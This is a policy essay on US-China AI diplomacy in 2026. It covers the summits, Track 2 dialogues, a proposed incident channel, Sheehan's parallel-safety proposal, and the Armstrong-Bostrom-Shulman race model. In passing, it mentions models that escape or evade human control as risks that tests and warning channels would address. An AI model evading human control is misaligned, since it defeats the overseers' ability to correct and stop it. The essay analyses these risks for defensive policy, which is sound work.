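Power use is a good check because a large data centre's electricity demand is hard to hide. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a site drawing 1 gigawatt is running about 500,000 chips. A site with huge halls that draws very little power is probably idle, as much of China's new capacity reportedly was in early 2025.

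Counting the chips inside a country can mislead because leading Chinese companies train their best models on chips they rent abroad. A satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show whether its owner or a ministry chose the work done there.

The table doesn't show who directs the staff or who can stop the work. Outsiders usually learn that a government can stop something when it stops it, as Beijing did with Ant Group's share sale. An order moving researchers to a new project may leave no public trace. Even the prototype chip-making machine in Shenzhen stayed secret for months.

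A published model shows the least that its developer can do. The developer may be capable of much more, and this matters more as companies hold back their strongest models. Intentions are even harder to verify, because a government could truthfully say that it has no AGI project and then start one a month later.

Official talks could therefore be most useful on exactly the questions that satellites and customs records can't answer.

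### The three summits of 2026

The two governments had held official talks on AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans called them "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. They did not meet again on the subject for two years.

#### Beijing, 14 and 15 May

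*US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that the delegations at the Beijing summit discussed a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Four days after the summit ended, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI. The announcement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), gave no date or agenda. According to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue*, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, nonetheless counted talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements.

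#### Washington, 23 to 25 September

The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, shortly before Xi arrived in Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry's one-sentence confirmation, which includes nothing about what the officials discussed.

At the end of the visit, the Chinese side published a list of eight results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The seventh created the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, in which officials would discuss the technology's risks and benefits, with the next session planned for November. The two countries also agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Separately, their armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

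*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the same talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the two sides would meet by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that, according to the White House, both presidents had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese list uses only "AI". The difference in terms is a poor start for talks meant to prevent misunderstandings, but it is probably harmless, because the administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, as it did days later in its Accord with six companies.

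#### Shenzhen, 19 November

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the talks' purpose in a speech in New York on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said they were meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them. An honest exchange would reveal something about who decides on publication in each country. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that no public statement said who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

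In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that their countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The two leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither a completed November session on AI nor a working incident channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on guardrails, but Xinhua's longer account does not, so the agreement may have been only a phrase.

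The United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the meeting. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the new restrictions as a test of the improved relationship.

By early December, the visible results were one short session on AI and a promise to set up a warning channel. None of the published texts contains a budget, a figure for computing power or an account of who gives orders to whom. Officials may have told each other more in private. That would be enough to correct the beliefs of those present, but it would not reach Congress, provincial leaders or the journalists who also shape policy.

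### How each side explained the other's interest

In May, Bessent said Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead in AI. Asia Times (2026) reported that, before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the advantage. They cited the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries that July.

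Each side thus read the other's willingness to talk as a sign of weakness. Model tests suggest that Bessent was closer to the truth about who was ahead. He was not necessarily right about Beijing's motives, because Chinese officials had their own reasons to worry about AI escaping human control, as the *Qiushi* essay later showed.

In May, a working group at the National Committee on American Foreign Policy, a New York think tank, warned that the wider US-China relationship could return to "misperception as to who has the upper hand" and recommended more channels of communication (NCAFP 2026). More channels may well help, but each government will also interpret any offer to open one.

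### The Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue

Unofficial talks, which diplomats call Track 2, have been going on for much longer. In October 2019 the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's security centre began a dialogue on AI and international security between experts who do not represent their governments. The two institutions had held 14 rounds by June 2026, and continued through the two years without official talks.

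Each side has published three reports on AI terminology, according to CISS, the Tsinghua centre. These are useful because American and Chinese developers may mean different things by AGI, and translations of the Chinese word *tongyong* can make a general-purpose chatbot sound like a step towards AGI. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, writes that unofficial talks have also covered loss of control, cyber attacks and biological risks, and that many experts on both sides have similar worries.

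It is harder to tell whether the meetings have changed what people believe about the other country's programme. The centre's June report, which draws on the dialogue, contains mixed evidence. In it, Lu Chuanying writes that the United States began planning systematically for AGI with a White House report in 2016, but the 2016 report said general AI was at least decades away. Lu also presents Stargate as the main instrument of a January 2025 order on AI infrastructure, but Biden signed that order a week before Stargate's private owners announced their venture.

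Lu is broadly right, though, that the American government mostly plans, pays for basic research and regulates safety, while a few large companies do the technical work. Lu's mistakes show that misunderstandings of American coordination can persist in a centre that had been talking to Brookings for nearly seven years, but not that the dialogue failed, because it is unclear whether Lu attended any of the meetings.

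#### Designing a warning channel

In another essay in the same report, Qi Haotian of Peking University recommends limiting an incident channel to establishing whether a dangerous AI malfunction is real, contained, disguised or still spreading. The two governments would agree in advance on a short form listing when the incident happened, which sectors it affected, how confident they were about its source, any signs of disguise, and what they had done to contain it. They would leave the question of blame until later.

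Dong Ting of the Tsinghua centre compares this with the Cold War hotline. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Americans took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a crucial letter from Khrushchev. In June 1963 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a direct link, which they first used in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. The hotline gave leaders a few hours before they had to react, though it resolved none of their basic conflicts.

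A channel like this could stop an official from mistaking an escaped model for a deliberate attack, but the official wouldn't learn from it whether Beijing directs DeepSeek's research. Qi also doubts that recognising a shared danger is enough to end a spiral of mutual suspicion.

### Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel"

In July, Sheehan (2026) proposed in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that each country improve the safety of its own AI because it considers this essential to its own security, whatever the other does. The two would then share some of what they learned, such as new threats and ways to test whether a model can design a dangerous germ or evade human control. Binding agreements would be welcome but not required. This makes the proposal much less demanding than a treaty, which would require each government to accept limits and check that the other was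 keeping to them.

Each country could learn from the other. American researchers have more experience of testing frontier models, and Chinese regulators have spent four years building a system to register and test models. Sheehan judges that this system has not greatly slowed innovation.

The part of the proposal most relevant to misperception is what Sheehan calls mutual awareness. He thinks leaders who know nothing about the other side's safeguards will assume that it is racing recklessly and ignoring safety. Structured talks would let officials explain rules that outsiders often badly misunderstand.

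Sheehan thinks specialists who question each other for a few days can often tell whether the other side has thought hard about a problem. They would gain confidence in the other side's understanding, which is some guide to what it may do. Sheehan does not expect either side to believe the other's promises, however. If Chinese officials say they take a risk "very seriously", the Americans can't simply accept that.

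Talks seem a realistic way to correct the beliefs, but this depends on who attends. AI testers in both countries mostly lack the authority to act on what they find, so a meeting of testers could reveal a lot about technical skill but very little about who makes decisions. The reverse could be true of a meeting of senior officials.

Sheehan also insists that the talks must not become a bargain in which China offers more safety in return for looser chip controls. A government that adopts a safety measure as a concession will probably carry it out half-heartedly. If Chinese officials want only such a bargain, he thinks the Americans should walk away. The official dialogue has started badly on this point, because its first session was part of the trade negotiations and the American who speaks for it most often is the treasury secretary.

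### Talks can be used to deceive

A government with something to hide may welcome talks, because it could use them to make its AI programme look smaller, safer or less organised than it is. Khrushchev misled in the other direction, by making the Soviet missile force look larger than it was.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the rival is sincere about safety. A sincere government would send well-prepared experts 90 per cent of the time, and an insincere one 60 per cent of the time, because good experts are useful for appearances. When such experts arrive, the chance that the rival is sincere rises only to

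0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60 per cent.

Now suppose the rival lets foreigners measure the power use of its largest data centres, which an insincere government would do only 10 per cent of the time. The chance then rises to

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 90 per cent.

The percentages are invented, but in any dialogue a statement is most informative when a dishonest government would find it hard to make. Sheehan partly agrees, since he wants officials to combine what they hear with a clear view of the other side's interests. Independent checks also help. An official told that a project is small can compare the claim with chip sales and electricity records, though these can't show who is in charge.

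### Disclosure can help spies

Working out how to test for a dangerous ability can be close to working out how to build it. Sheehan suggests weighing how much each exchange would improve safety against how much it would improve capability. He thinks a technique that made models 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable would be worth sharing even with an adversary. Where the trade-off is less favourable, he would share only general approaches to testing.

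Reporting accidents carries a similar risk. A government that warns its rival about an escaped model may also reveal what the model can do and which defences failed. Companies will be reluctant to share such details with their own government if they expect a foreign competitor to learn them.

Fear of leaks also makes ordinary contact harder. Because of China's travel limits, the people who could best explain how independently its AI companies work may now be among the least likely to attend a conference in Washington.

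The six questions about coordination are less sensitive than the technology, however. A government could say which official can halt a training run, or whether a ministry assigns computing power to companies, without describing how any model works. The answers would still help a foreign intelligence service decide whom to watch, so governments may refuse to share them. But sharing them would be much less risky than handing over a model or its test results, and would do the most to correct a mistaken belief in central control.

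### Accurate information can alarm

The satellite photographs that disproved the missile gap also showed far more medium-range Soviet launchers than analysts had expected. Better information on China could likewise reduce some fears and raise others. An American official might worry less about state direction after learning more about DeepSeek, but more after learning more about the chip project in Shenzhen.

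There is also a theoretical reason to expect better information to cause trouble, even when it reveals nothing shocking. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI and concluded that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities.

The model works as follows:

- Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and μ.
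- Each team chooses a level of precaution, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins.
- The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.
- If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

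Suppose there are two teams and each knows both capabilities. The leader is ahead by Δ and takes precautions s. The other team can win by taking slightly less than s − Δ, which would give it an average score of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). Cutting its precautions pays if

s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e.

So the leader can afford precautions of at most Δ/e. With a small lead or a bitter rivalry, that isn't much.

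If each team knows only its own capability, it takes precautions of c/(1 + e). If it doesn't know even that, it takes precautions of μ/(2e). Precautions can't exceed 1 in any of the three cases. The table gives the average chance of disaster for e = 0.5, assuming that a leading team that knows how far ahead it is will be as careful as it can be without losing its lead.

| What the teams know | μ = 1 | μ = 2 |
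|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 19% |
| Both teams' | 42% | 23% |

Risk is lowest in both columns when teams have no information about capability, because a team that doesn't know where it stands has no particular reason to take risks, whereas a team that knows it is weak does. But governments already know a good deal about their own programmes, so disclosure between Washington and Beijing would be more like moving from the middle row to the bottom one. That move raises the risk when capability matters a lot compared with precautions (μ = 2) and lowers it when capability matters less (μ = 1). The general warning about information is therefore weaker in this case.

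The results also depend on the model's assumptions that there is one race with one winner, that every precaution slows a team down, and that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. It assumes that the teams cannot negotiate or punish each other later. Most importantly, it assumes that teams may be uncertain but are never systematically wrong, so it cannot represent a government that overestimates its rival's progress.

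Adding such a mistake changes the result. Suppose that e = 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.4 but thinks its lead is only 0.1. It will take precautions of 0.2 when its real lead would allow 0.8, and learning the truth would make it much more careful. A leader that had overestimated its lead by the same amount would become much less careful. Whether information helps therefore depends on the direction of the error. American companies that exaggerated Chinese progress in the summer of 2026 might have slowed down if they had known the truth, while those that dismissed DeepSeek in 2024 might have sped up.

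In the model, the teams also share information only about capability. Sheehan and Bessent want the two countries to share methods of testing and control, which could reduce how much precautions slow a team down. If a shared method halved the speed lost to each precaution, a leader with the same lead could take twice as many precautions, up to the maximum.
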